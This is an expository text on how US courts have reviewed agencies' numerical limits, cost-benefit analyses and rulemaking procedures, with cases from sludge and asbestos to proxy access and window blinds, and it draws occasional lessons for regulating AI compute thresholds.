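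Sewage plants sell or give away some of their sludge as fertilizer, although it contains metals that build up in soil. The Clean Water Act requires EPA to set limits that protect people and the environment from each pollutant's reasonably anticipated harm. In *Leather Industries of America v. EPA* (1994), the D.C. Circuit reviewed limits for ten metals and sent several back to the agency.

EPA had calculated most of the limits from risk. It modeled 14 ways metals in sludge could reach people or the environment, and worked out how much of each metal a hectare could safely hold. For arsenic this was 41 kilograms. It then assumed that farmers and other users would spread ten metric tons of sludge on each hectare every year for a hundred years, or 1,000 metric tons. Forty-one kilograms of arsenic in 1,000 metric tons of sludge is 41 milligrams per kilogram, and this became the risk-based limit.

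EPA also surveyed the sludge that plants were already producing and calculated the 99th-percentile level of each metal. To qualify as "clean" and avoid extra record-keeping or labeling, sludge had to meet the stricter of the risk-based limit and this 99th-percentile limit. For chromium and selenium, the 99th-percentile limit was stricter.

The court rejected EPA's defense of these limits as a margin of safety because an agency has to base such a margin on an analysis of risk, not just choose a lower number. EPA also argued that current sludge was safe and that the limits would keep it from getting worse, but the safety of current sludge does not show that sludge with somewhat more chromium would be dangerous. *Waukesha* was different because Congress had ordered EPA to preserve existing protections, while here EPA had made up a similar rule under a statute that required limits based on harm.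 EPA pointed out that plants could avoid the "clean" limits by keeping records, but the court reviewed those limits the same way because plants that missed them faced real burdens.

A regulator of AI models could make the same mistake with a proxy threshold. A threshold set to cover the 1% of models trained with the most computing power would reflect how much computing power developers used in a particular year. The regulator would still have to show that models above the threshold were more dangerous.

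EPA also lost on some of its risk-based limits. It considered its hundred-year assumption conservative because hardly any site would receive so much sludge for so long. Milwaukee's sewage district and other producers objected that users spread heat-dried sludge more thinly and for fewer years. EPA had data on this and gave no reason for ignoring them. It could use a simple rule that did not fit every case perfectly, but it had to explain why it applied the rule to a product that its own data showed to be different. For selenium, EPA had assumed that people would spend a lot of time at sites they rarely visit, and it had no data to support one of the chromium limits. Conservative assumptions had helped the agency in the nuclear waste cases, where its opponents said that it was understating the danger, but they are less useful against companies that say the agency is overstating it.

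### Four hundred and twenty-eight limits at once

By the late 1980s, OSHA was still enforcing hundreds of workplace limits it had adopted from existing lists around 1971. Setting a new limit for one chemical could take years, so in 1989 it issued a single rule covering 428 substances. It tightened 212 limits, added 164 new ones and left the other 52 unchanged. Industry groups thought some limits were too strict, and unions thought some were too weak.

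In *AFL-CIO v. OSHA* (1992), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the whole rule. The court let OSHA cover many substances in one rulemaking but said it had to support each limit separately, including with the finding of significant risk that the *Benzene* decision requires. OSHA had usually summarized studies of a substance's harmful effects and declared the risk significant without estimating how likely those effects were at the levels workers breathed. It had also set limits for many substances by dividing the lowest harmful dose by a safety factor. OSHA had not explained how it chose these factors, the court found, though the court did not rule out their use.

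The ruling hurt workers because OSHA went back to the old limits, most of which are still in force. The court applied the substantial evidence test, but the significant-risk requirement probably mattered more, because OSHA had to meet it for each of 428 substances. Analyzing them all thoroughly could have taken decades. An agency that wants to set many limits at once could still group substances, but it would need evidence that those in each group pose similar risks.

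### When the statute names the experts

Congress sometimes narrows the choice of a number by telling an agency whose advice to follow. In 1992 it directed EPA to set radiation standards for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain, and required them to be "based upon and consistent with" the findings of the National Academy of Sciences. The Academy reported in 1995 that it saw no scientific basis for limiting the standard to 10,000 years. It recommended protecting people at the time of greatest risk, which could come hundreds of thousands of years in the future, and thought scientists could assess the site's geology about a million years ahead.

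EPA chose 10,000 years anyway, arguing that predictions become less reliable over longer periods and that it had used 10,000 years in other rules. Under an ordinary statute, those reasons might have been enough. But in *Nuclear Energy Institute v. EPA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit held that a standard cannot be consistent with the Academy's findings if it rejects one of them, and vacated the 10,000-year limit. The court suggested that EPA might have had room to adapt the Academy's advice to its own policy concerns, but EPA had not tried to.

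In 2008 EPA extended the standard to a million years. It kept the existing limit of 15 millirems of radiation a year for the first 10,000 years and set a limit of 100 millirems a year for the remaining 990,000.

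## Weighing the costs and benefits of a rule

EPA could defend its air quality standards without showing that they were worth their cost, because the Clean Air Act barred it from considering cost when setting them. Most regulators have to address whether their rules are worth the cost. Some statutes require an agency to consider economic effects, and a court may also fault a cost-benefit analysis that an agency chose to rely on. In *Michigan v. EPA*, EPA lost because it had declared cost irrelevant. The SEC lost the best-known case about a cost-benefit finding even though it had discussed costs and benefits at length.

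### The proxy access rule

Shareholders elect a public company's directors, mostly by filling in a proxy card before the annual meeting. The company sends out the card, which normally lists only the current board's nominees. A shareholder who prefers someone else can run a proxy contest by sending out separate materials and campaigning for votes. In 2010 the SEC voted 3-2 to adopt Rule 14a-11, which required a company to include shareholders' candidates on the company's card. To use the rule, a shareholder or group had to have held at least 3% of the voting power for three years and could not be seeking control of the company.

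The SEC concluded that the rule could improve boards and raise the value of shares, and that these potential benefits justified its costs. Two business groups sued, and in *Business Roundtable v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2011) the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule. The securities laws require the SEC, unlike most agencies, to consider a rule's effect on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation." Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for a unanimous panel, began with this duty and held that a rule is arbitrary if the SEC fails to inform itself, the public and Congress of its economic consequences. The court had already faulted the SEC's economic analysis in 2005 and 2010.

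The business groups objected mainly to the cost of contested elections. The Chamber of Commerce had told the SEC that recent proxy contests had cost large companies between $4 million and $14 million and smaller ones between $800,000 and $3 million. The SEC replied that costs might be lower under the new rule. Directors might decide that their duties to the company barred them from spending its money to oppose a shareholder's candidate, and the ownership requirement would keep nominations rare. Ginsburg called the first point speculation, because the SEC had no evidence that boards ever hold back for this reason. A committee of the American Bar Association had told it that a board would be obliged to oppose a candidate it thought inferior. The ownership requirement affected how often contests would happen but had no bearing on the cost of each one. The SEC had neither estimated that cost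 itself nor claimed that it could not.

The evidence for the benefits was mixed. The SEC relied on two studies, one of boards that included some dissident directors and one of proxy contests in general. It admitted that the long-term results of the first were hard to interpret. Opponents of the rule had submitted studies with contrary findings. In one, companies where dissidents won seats did worse than their peers by 19% to 40% over the next two years. The SEC discounted these studies because of their methods, their acknowledged limitations and questions that later research had raised. Ginsburg found the SEC's two studies "relatively unpersuasive" and held that they did not support its conclusion.

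He also objected to how the SEC assigned costs. The SEC acknowledged that election contests might distract managers and take up the board's time, but it attributed these costs, and not the benefits of contests, to state law, which gives shareholders the right to nominate and elect directors. An economic analysis compares what would happen with the rule and without it. If the rule leads to more contests, both their costs and their benefits are effects of the rule, whatever the legal source of the right.

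The SEC did win one argument about numbers. It had first estimated that shareholders would use the rule at 269 companies a year, but lowered the estimate to 51 in the final version. The business groups called the change unreasonable, but the court accepted it. The final rule required shareholders to hold their shares for three years, up from one in the proposal. The SEC had also found what it considered a better indicator, the number of contested elections and board-related shareholder proposals in a recent year.

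But the SEC had not used the lower estimate consistently. When it described how much shareholders would save on printing and postage, it cited letters predicting that they would use the rule often, including one that expected nominations at hundreds of companies. When it discussed the cost of contests, it assumed they would be rare. It also never estimated how many of the new nominations would replace traditional proxy contests, so it could not tell whether the total number of contests would rise enough to produce a net benefit.

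The court found two more gaps in the SEC's analysis. Commenters had warned that union and government pension funds might threaten to nominate directors to win concessions for workers, and the SEC had not seriously assessed the potential cost. It had also applied the rule to mutual funds, whose shareholders already have legal protections. Many fund companies use a single board for all their funds, and a director elected at only one fund would disrupt that arrangement. The SEC answered that this cost would arise only if shareholders elected such a director, which Ginsburg called "an unutterably mindless reason" for applying the rule to mutual funds.

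### Whether the court asked for the impossible

In *Rational Boundaries for SEC Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Bruce Kraus and Connor Raso argue that the court quietly replaced the usual deference to an agency's experts with a burden of proof so heavy that no regulator could meet it in practice. Kraus had recently been a chief counsel in the SEC division that houses its economists. When he and Raso wrote, every challenge based on the duty to consider efficiency, competition and capital formation had succeeded, and the SEC had not reproposed any of the vacated rules. They also think the court's criticism of the economic evidence was wrong on the merits, and they note that the court struck the rule down even though Congress had expressly authorized it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a response to the financial crisis.

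Kraus and Raso assign the SEC some of the blame. The SEC began publishing cost-benefit analyses voluntarily in the 1970s, and Congress added the statutory duty in 1996, but the SEC never defined what "considering" these effects involved, so judges and opponents defined it instead. Kraus and Raso also point out that a commission of five members from two parties is unlikely to reason as coherently as an agency with a single head.

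The opinion itself answers part of this criticism, and its answer fits the broader argument of the law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner for closer review of cost-benefit analysis. The court asked for very little on the cost of contests. It said that the SEC should choose among competing estimates or at least "hazard a guess," and data on past contests were easy to find. In the 2005 case, it had also said that an agency unable to determine an exact cost could still give a range. The SEC could have multiplied 51 contests by the Chamber's figures and reported a total between about $41 million and $714 million a year, then explained why it expected the true cost to be near the bottom. It also needed no data to use the same assumption about frequency throughout.

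Kraus and Raso's argument is stronger on the rule's benefits. The rule had never taken effect, so the SEC could not observe how boards would perform under it and had to rely on studies of roughly similar situations. The agency gave reasons for preferring some studies to others, and the opinion lists those reasons without explaining why they were inadequate. In *Huntsman*, the same court let EPA choose between cancer models that differed by a factor of 3,000, largely because EPA had answered every objection. The SEC's other mistakes may have made the judges less willing to trust its reading of the studies.

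### Putting lives and years into money

The proxy rule involved only money, but for a safety rule an agency also has to compare money with deaths, often ones that would happen many years later. Economists have standard methods for this, and courts have reviewed how agencies use them.

Agencies use the value of a statistical life to put a dollar value on small reductions in the risk of death. Economists often derive it from wages. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of death. Ten thousand such workers would receive an extra $10 million a year, and on average one would die, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. The figure does not represent the worth of any particular person's life. Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994) cites a 1989 article that used wages to estimate a value of about $5 million. Agencies have not always had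 such a basis for their figures. *Federal Agency Valuations of Human Life* (1988), a report for the Administrative Conference of the United States, quotes an EPA official who told Congress that the $1 million figure used in analyzing asbestos rules was "in essence an arbitrary figure."

Discounting reduces the value of future costs and benefits so that an agency can compare them with present ones. Money available today can earn a return, so a dollar in thirty years is worth less than a dollar now. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the agency divides the future amount by 1.03 once for every year of delay.

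Often the agency doesn't know how likely a harm is. It can then turn the calculation around and ask how much risk the rule would have to remove for its benefits to equal its costs. This is called breakeven analysis. Suppose a rule would require the owner of a dam to spend $50 million now on strengthening it. A failure would kill 100 people, a loss of $1 billion at $10 million per statistical life. If the failure would happen right away, the work pays for itself by reducing the chance of failure by 5 percentage points, because 5% of $1 billion is $50 million. If the failure would happen thirty years from now, the result depends heavily on the discount rate:

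| Discount rate | Present value of the $1 billion loss | Reduction in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $1 billion | 5 percentage points |
| 2% | $552 million | 9.1 percentage points |
| 3% | $412 million | 12.1 percentage points |
| 7% | $131 million | 38.1 percentage points |

A breakeven figure shows how much a rule must reduce a risk to justify its costs, but the agency still needs a reason to believe that the rule would reduce the risk by that much. In the seatbelt case, the 13-point rise in belt use was a breakeven figure, and NHTSA still had to explain its prediction of how many people would wear the belts.

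### The asbestos ban

EPA spent ten years on a rule that would have ended nearly all use of asbestos in the United States. Asbestos fibers cause lung cancer and other fatal diseases. EPA reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that no level of exposure was free of risk. Its 1989 rule banned most asbestos products in three stages, ending in 1996. EPA expected the rule to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

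In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit vacated most of EPA's asbestos ban. The Toxic Substances Control Act allowed EPA to act against an "unreasonable risk" but required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The Act also required substantial evidence, which the court again read as a stricter test than arbitrary-and-capricious review.

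By EPA's totals, the ban cost roughly $2 million to $5 million for each life saved. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for the court, instead looked at each product separately:

| Banned product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207 million to $263 million | $6 million to $8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4 million to $5 million | $7 million to $8 million |
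| Coatings | 3.33 | $46 million to $181 million | $14 million to $54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128 million to $227 million | $43 million to $76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23 million to $34 million | $72 million to $106 million |

The average was much lower because brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected benefits, at relatively low cost. Smith thought that EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save a third of a life made its economic review "meaningless." He added in a footnote that swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people over thirteen years as asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings. The cost remained in dispute after the case, with Reason reporting researchers' estimate of $49 million per life for the whole ban. That was about ten times the wage-based value of a statistical life and far above the average implied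 by EPA's totals.

The court also criticized EPA for discounting costs but not lives in some of its results. Smith acknowledged that commentators disagree about discounting lives, but he held that EPA must treat both sides alike, because discounting only the costs makes a rule look better than it is. He accepted EPA's 3% rate but objected that EPA had discounted from the time workers breathed the fibers, when asbestos diseases usually appear long afterward. If a worker falls ill thirty years after exposure, a 3% rate reduces the value of preventing that illness by more than half, and EPA's method omitted this reduction.

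A larger problem was that EPA had counted the lives its bans would save only up to the year 2000. It called the lives saved after that "unquantified benefits" and relied on them to justify bans that looked far too expensive on the figures it had calculated. A twenty-year-old starting work when the court ruled would still be at risk more than thirty years after EPA's calculation ended. Smith wrote that unquantified benefits may tip the balance in a close case, but that an agency may not use them as a "trump card" to justify any cost. They are for effects that an agency cannot quantify after its best attempt, and EPA could have estimated the later lives with the method it had used for the earlier ones.

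That objection is sound, but it also weakens the court's own use of the figures. The costs per life in the table leave out every life saved after 2000, so they cannot show how expensive the bans were. A longer calculation would have added both costs and lives, and nobody knows which would have grown faster. The court left the choice of a period to EPA and ruled only that thirteen years was too short.

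EPA had also declined to assess the materials that would replace asbestos. This was the main weakness in its ban on asbestos brakes. The court was otherwise impressed by EPA's work on brakes and would have been "tempted to uphold" that ban. An engineering study that EPA itself commissioned had left open whether asbestos-free brakes would be safe on cars designed for asbestos ones. If they stopped cars less well, the added road deaths might exceed the cancer deaths avoided.

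The likely substitutes for asbestos pipe were iron and PVC, a plastic made from vinyl chloride. Smith noted EPA's estimate that plants making PVC could cause up to twenty cancer deaths a year. Using that estimate was unfair to the ban, because it described plants before EPA began to regulate them. But EPA conceded that making either substitute might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. It then dismissed the risk from iron pipe as probably overestimated, but offered no evidence for this.

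Finally, the court faulted EPA for comparing a complete ban only with no new regulation. EPA had not calculated how many lives warning labels or stricter workplace rules would save, or at what cost, so it could not show that a ban was the least burdensome adequate measure. Congress removed the phrase "least burdensome" when it amended this part of the Act in 2016. Rothschild (2024) defends the asbestos rule against what the article calls myths, and covers the amendments and the White House budget office's interference in the rule.

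### Benefits that nobody can measure

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates trading in derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as the price of wheat or an interest rate. In 2003 it exempted most mutual funds from its registration requirements. Many people later blamed poorly regulated derivatives for the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and Congress gave the CFTC more power in the Dodd-Frank Act. In 2012 the CFTC narrowed the exemption, requiring funds to register if they traded more than a limited amount of derivatives for purposes other than hedging. It also adopted new reporting requirements.

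The mutual fund industry's association and the Chamber of Commerce challenged the CFTC's rule, relying on *Business Roundtable*. They argued in part that the agency had not quantified how much its data collection would help prevent future crises. In *Investment Co. Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2013), the D.C. Circuit upheld the rule. Judge Sentelle, who had joined the *Business Roundtable* opinion two years earlier, wrote that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable." The statute told the CFTC to "consider" and "evaluate" costs and benefits in light of five factors, including protection of the public and sound risk management. Sentelle noted that when Congress wants a rigorous quantitative analysis, it writes that into the statute. The CFTC had discussed each factor in words, which the court found sufficient.

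Sentelle distinguished *Business Roundtable* mainly because the CFTC had considered existing regulation. The SEC had barely explained why mutual fund shareholders needed proxy access on top of the protections they already had. The CFTC had examined the SEC's oversight of funds that trade derivatives, identified gaps in it, and proposed a second rule to keep the two agencies' requirements from overlapping. The challengers said the second rule might create costs the CFTC had ignored. Sentelle answered that nobody can calculate the cost of a regulation that does not exist yet, and that the challengers could contest the rule once it existed.

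The challengers also complained that the CFTC lacked data on the market. The CFTC had admitted this and given it as one reason for requiring reports. Sentelle refused to make the agency obtain the data before adopting a rule to collect them. This reasoning is most useful for disclosure rules, and a regulator could use it to defend requiring AI developers to report the results of safety tests. A lack of data is a much weaker argument for an expensive limit on what developers may build.

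The asbestos and derivatives cases came out differently partly because of their statutes. EPA had to show with substantial evidence that it had chosen the least burdensome adequate measure, while the CFTC only had to consider and evaluate costs and benefits. But the SEC lost *Business Roundtable* even though its duty was also only to "consider" certain effects. Whether the agencies could have measured what they left out matters more than the statutes. EPA had a method for counting lives saved but didn't apply it to the years after 2000, and the SEC had received comments with the costs of past proxy contests. The CFTC had no comparable method for estimating how much a set of reports would reduce the chance of a financial crisis.

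The unmeasured benefits also had much more to outweigh in the asbestos case. For shingles, EPA's own figures showed a cost of at least $72 million per life saved, and the lives it had not counted would have had to make up nearly all of the difference between the ban's costs and its measured benefits. The derivatives opinion contains no cost estimate for the CFTC's rule, so the court never had to decide whether preventing crises was worth a particular sum. When an agency has a large cost estimate and an unmeasured benefit, a breakeven calculation can at least show how large the benefit would have to be to match the cost. It would not have saved the bans on pipe and shingles, but it would have shown how many lives EPA was relying on the bans to save in later years.

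### Share buybacks and later rulings

A company may buy back its own shares because it thinks they are cheap, which is good news for investors, or because a higher profit per share would trigger bonuses for executives. In 2023 the SEC required companies to explain why they buy back shares and to report their daily purchases once a quarter. When it proposed the rule, the SEC said it could not quantify many of the economic effects and asked the public for data that would help.

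The Chamber of Commerce and other business groups answered with three suggestions. The SEC could use existing databases to see how executives' pay depends on earnings per share and whether buybacks follow. It could repeat, with American data, a British study of how many companies had used buybacks to trigger bonuses. It could also look at how investors responded in countries that already required more frequent disclosure. The SEC adopted the rule without discussing any of these suggestions and repeated that it had quantified the effects "wherever possible."

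In *Chamber of Commerce v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2023), the Fifth Circuit ruled against the SEC in another opinion by Judge Smith. He first rejected the Chamber's claim that the SEC must quantify economic effects whenever it can. The securities laws require the SEC to "consider" those effects, and a discussion in words can satisfy that requirement. Smith read *Business Roundtable* narrowly, as a case in which speculation amounted to no economic analysis. He also cited a 2022 decision in which the D.C. Circuit allowed the SEC to rely on "informed conjecture."

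The SEC lost because its only reason for not quantifying the effects was that it claimed it couldn't, and it had ignored three proposals for how to do so. It cited *Prometheus*, under which agencies generally need not conduct their own studies. Smith replied that in *Prometheus* the agency had asked for data and received almost none, while the SEC had received what it asked for. The SEC's lawyers first discussed the proposals at oral argument, which was too late under *Chenery*.

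The court also held that the SEC had not shown a benefit. The SEC argued that investors were uncertain about companies' motives, and that it didn't have to prove that improper buybacks were common. Smith disagreed, reasoning that sensible people worry about an uncertainty in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is. If improper buybacks are very rare, investors have little reason to want the information. This standard is more demanding than the one in the derivatives decision, where the D.C. Circuit did not ask the CFTC how likely another crisis was. The two decisions may still be compatible, since a financial crisis had just occurred and nobody doubted how much damage it had done. Smith contrasted harms that are unlikely or small with harms that are both likely and large, and did not discuss a harm that is unlikely but enormous.

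The court at first left the rule in place and gave the SEC 30 days to correct it, because the court saw "at least a serious possibility" that the SEC could do so, according to the law firm Debevoise (2023). The SEC did not correct the rule in time, and the court vacated it that December.

Courts have since faulted the SEC for similar omissions. In July 2025 the Eleventh Circuit vacated an SEC order about who pays for a database of stock trades, partly because the SEC had relied on a 2016 economic analysis even though the system's costs had since grown. A month later the Fifth Circuit sent back two SEC rules, one on short sales and one on securities loans, without vacating either. The SEC had adopted them on the same day without analyzing their combined economic effect. In both cases the SEC had done an economic analysis but left out something it knew about.

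### Current White House guidance

The White House has its own requirements for cost-benefit analysis. Executive Order 12866, issued in 1993, tells agencies to adopt a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. Agencies send their major rules and analyses to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) in the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Independent commissions such as the SEC and CFTC were exempt from this review for decades, and Kraus and Raso partly blamed the SEC's poor record in court on its lack of contact with OIRA's experts.

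Executive Order 14215 ended that exemption in February 2025. The White House's *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) tells agencies to assess the costs and benefits of a planned rule and of the alternatives, including not regulating, as far as the law permits. It also tells them to use the best scientific, technical and economic information reasonably available. A new AI commission would therefore probably have to send its major rules to OIRA too, unless Congress or a later president decided otherwise.

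OMB's Circular A-4 explains how to do the analysis, and the version now in force dates from 2003. The Biden administration replaced it in 2023, but OMB reinstated it in February 2025, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump had ordered the change in Executive Order 14192, which EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes. The order also requires agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one.

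The two versions discount future effects at considerably different rates. Under the 2003 circular, agencies use both 3% and 7%. The 2023 version used 2%, and the law firm Bergeson & Campbell notes that this rate gradually fell to 1.1% for effects in the 2160s and early 2170s. In the dam example, returning to the older rates raises the necessary reduction in risk from 9.1 percentage points to 12.1 at 3% or 38.1 at 7%. The gap is wider for more distant harms. Preventing a dollar of harm a century from now is worth about 5 cents today at 3% and about a tenth of a cent at 7%.

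Critics say that the White House has also become less interested in benefits. The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025) points out that in his first term President Trump limited the regulatory costs agencies could impose and made them repeal two rules for each new one, and that neither requirement took account of benefits. In October 2025 OIRA issued a memorandum on speeding up its review of deregulatory actions, which Sidley's *OMB's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs Issues New Guidance* (2025) describes as part of the administration's focus on deregulation. Farber's *Regulatory Blind Spots* (2026) argues that agencies now seem to overlook key benefits of the rules they are repealing. EPA's repeal of the stricter power plant standards fits that description, since the agency did not put a value on the harm to health.

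Nobody can sue an agency merely for violating the executive order or the circular. But a court can review an analysis that the agency used to justify its decision, and the Fifth Circuit noted in the buyback case that a "serious flaw" in such an analysis can make the rule unreasonable. The same standard has applied to repeals since *State Farm*. An agency that counts the money a repeal saves but ignores the harm it expects the repeal to cause is open to much the same criticism that Ginsburg made of the SEC, which had attributed the costs of election contests to state law but their benefits to its own rule.

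## Answering comments, considering alternatives and changing the number later

The SEC lost the buyback case because it asked the public how to measure the rule's effects and then ignored the suggestions. An agency can lose this way even when its number is sound. Before adopting a rule, the agency has to show the public what the number depends on and answer serious objections. If it changes the number later, it has to explain the change.

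### Showing the public the evidence

Cords on window blinds can strangle small children. In 2022 the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted a rule that effectively banned accessible cords on custom-made blinds. An industry standard had already done the same for ready-made ones. The manufacturers sued, and in *Window Covering Manufacturers Association v. Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2023) the D.C. Circuit vacated the rule. The judges accepted that cords are dangerous and that the industry's voluntary standard for custom blinds was too weak. The Commission lost because of how it handled its data, cost estimate and deadline.

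The Commission valued the rule's benefits at about $23 million. It started from 209 deaths and near-deaths between 2009 and 2021, which it had found in newspaper clippings, death certificates, hospital reports and other sources. It did not publish the reports on these incidents. The manufacturers filed requests under the Freedom of Information Act and received about a third of the reports, heavily redacted. After they sued, the Commission gave them a spreadsheet of summaries.

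Judge Florence Pan, writing for the court, held that an agency must publish the most critical facts behind a rule while people can still dispute them. Giving one party a summary during a lawsuit was too late. The manufacturers also had to show that the secrecy had harmed them, but they needed only "something useful to say" about the data, not proof that they would have changed the Commission's mind. They had already pointed out that injuries peaked in 2009 and 2010, perhaps because of one kind of shade that the industry had since fixed. They had complained, too, that the data did not give the age of the blinds, so nobody could tell whether the newer voluntary standards were working. With the reports, they could have tested both points.

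In the 2002 air quality case, the court had held that the duty to disclose does not require an agency relying on a published study to obtain and release the researchers' raw data. The Commission, however, already had the incident reports and chose not to publish them.

Agencies must disclose their methods as well as their data. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit struck down parts of a rule on truckers' working hours because the agency revealed only after the comment period how it had calculated the rise in crash risk over a long day of driving. The same reasoning would require agencies to disclose assumptions and computer code if nobody could check the result without them.

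Judges have required such disclosure since the 1970s, although the text of the APA does not plainly demand it. Kavanaugh, then a D.C. Circuit judge, wrote in 2008 that the requirement had a shaky legal foundation. The Supreme Court, where he now sits, has never squarely ruled on it, but an agency that counts on courts rejecting the requirement puts its rule at serious risk.

### Trade secrets and classified evidence

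The Commission said it had withheld the reports to protect families' privacy and manufacturers' confidential information. Pan answered that it could have blacked out the sensitive parts. The product safety act protects trade secrets and information about manufacturers, but the D.C. Circuit did not read it as permission to withhold everything. Pan pointed to an earlier dispute over all-terrain vehicles, in which the Commission had planned a public library of injury information and let manufacturers object to particular disclosures.

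Once a case is in court, judges can let the parties' lawyers read confidential parts of the record under a protective order. This helps the judges check the agency's work, but it does not give the public a chance to comment. An agency that relies on companies' confidential information therefore needs to publish a version of it detailed enough for outsiders to criticize.

Classified evidence is harder to deal with because an agency often cannot show it even to the other side's lawyers. The APA exempts military and foreign affairs functions from notice and comment, but a domestic safety rule would not automatically qualify. Most of the court decisions on classified evidence concern orders against particular people or companies. In *Jifry v. FAA* (2004), the D.C. Circuit upheld the revocation of two foreign pilots' certificates after reading classified evidence that the pilots were not shown.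 In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the same court held that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence before the order was made.

These cases suggest that a court would read classified evidence in private, but they don't settle whether such evidence could be the main support for a rule that binds a whole industry. The Supreme Court avoided a similar difficulty in 2025 by relying only on the public record when it upheld the law forcing the sale of TikTok. A regulator would be safest if its unclassified evidence were enough to justify the threshold and it used classified material only as confirmation.

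### Which comments need an answer

Agencies often receive thousands of comments but must answer only the significant ones, meaning roughly those that give a reason and would cast doubt on the rule if they were right. In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024), the Supreme Court split 5-4 over whether EPA had received such a comment and answered it.

The Clean Air Act requires each state to limit pollution that drifts into other states. EPA found that 23 states had failed to submit adequate plans for ozone, and in 2023 it imposed a single federal plan on all of them. To decide how much factories and power plants should spend on controls, it looked for the "knee in the curve," the point after which further spending would do little to clean the air downwind. Lawsuits over the states' own plans then blocked EPA from applying the federal plan in 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 accounted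 for more than 70% of the emissions EPA had meant to address.

Some of the remaining states and several industries asked the Court to pause the plan while they challenged it. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, agreed that they would probably win. Commenters had warned EPA that if it treated some states differently than it planned, it would need "a new assessment and modeling of contribution." EPA had responded with a clause that kept the plan in force for the remaining states if others dropped out. Gorsuch took this as a sign that EPA understood the problem, but wrote that "awareness is not itself an explanation." EPA had not said why the same controls would still be cost-effective with fewer states, and its lawyer admitted at oral argument that he could not be certain of it.

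Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the commenters had not raised the objection the majority attributed to them. The sentence about a new assessment came from a complaint that EPA had proposed its federal plan before it finished reviewing the states' plans. It did not mention states dropping out of a final plan or say that the right level of control might change. Barrett also thought that EPA's method made the number of states irrelevant. EPA had used nationwide data to estimate, for example, that power plants could run one kind of existing equipment fully for about $1,600 per ton of pollution avoided. That cost does not depend on how many other states are in the plan.

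Barrett has the better reading of the comment. She also cites nearly 1,100 pages of responses from EPA, which suggest that the agency was trying to answer people. But EPA had foreseen that states might drop out, and a few sentences about its nationwide data might have satisfied the majority. EPA gave that explanation in April 2024, when it refused to reconsider the plan. By then the plan had been published for ten months, and the majority held that the Clean Air Act barred the Court from considering the explanation. An agency therefore cannot safely rely on the exact wording of a weak comment. It should work out the strongest objection the comment might support and answer that.

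In the window blind case, the Commission responded poorly to comments on its 180-day compliance deadline. At least 401 commenters said they could not comply in time. The Small Business Administration was also worried, and the Commission's own staff recommended one or two years, noting that a delay would barely reduce the rule's benefits because people keep old blinds for years. The Commission relied instead on one manufacturer, who called 180 days "more than sufficient." An agency may side with one commenter against hundreds, but the Commission did not explain why it believed this one.

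The agency made a similar mistake about cost. Commenters told it repeatedly that its estimate used the prices of ready-made blinds, although custom ones cost more. The Commission argued that its high estimate allowed for this, but it had used the same prices for both its low and high estimates. Pan also noticed arithmetic errors, including a line where 54.4% of 134,867 was listed as zero.

### Alternatives and late evidence

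An agency must consider the alternatives that its statute names and those that are already part of the policy it is changing, like the airbags in *State Farm*. It must also respond when commenters propose a specific alternative and give good reasons for it. It doesn't have to study every imaginable alternative, just as the Supreme Court said in *Ohio* that EPA did not need to analyze every possible combination of states. In 2020 the Court applied the principle from *State Farm* to a program that protected some young immigrants from deportation and made them eligible for benefits such as work permits. The government had decided that the benefits were illegal, and the Court held that it was arbitrary to end the whole program without considering whether to keep only the protection from deportation.

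The product safety act names one alternative, a voluntary industry standard. The Commission proposed its rule on blinds in January 2022, and the manufacturers approved a stricter voluntary standard that August. They later argued that the Commission should have discussed this standard in its proposal. The court disagreed, because an agency does not have to evaluate an unfinished draft. The Commission explained in its final rule that November why the new standard was inadequate. For example, the standard still allowed some devices to expose 36 inches of cord when someone pulled them.

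The manufacturers also complained that the Commission had changed its cost-benefit analysis after the comment period. The court allowed this because the proposal had described the main uncertainties and suggested that the cost estimate might rise. Judges call such a change a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that commenters should have anticipated it. An agency can therefore update its figures without starting over. If the final rule depends on important new data or a new method, the agency is safer publishing them and reopening the comment period.

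### Changing the number

A threshold for a technology that changes quickly will soon need revision, and some AI bills would let a regulator update computing-power thresholds. In *State Farm*, the Supreme Court required a "reasoned analysis" when an agency reverses itself but did not say how much analysis would be enough. It answered that question in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009).

For years the Federal Communications Commission had generally not punished broadcasters for a single, passing swear word. In 2004 it changed that policy, then applied the new one to live awards shows on which Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn. The Supreme Court upheld the change, 5-4. Justice Scalia wrote that an agency must acknowledge that it is changing its policy and give good reasons for the new one. The agency does not have to convince judges that the new reasons are better than the old. But it must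 give a more detailed explanation when the new policy depends on factual findings that contradict earlier ones, or when people have seriously relied on the old policy.

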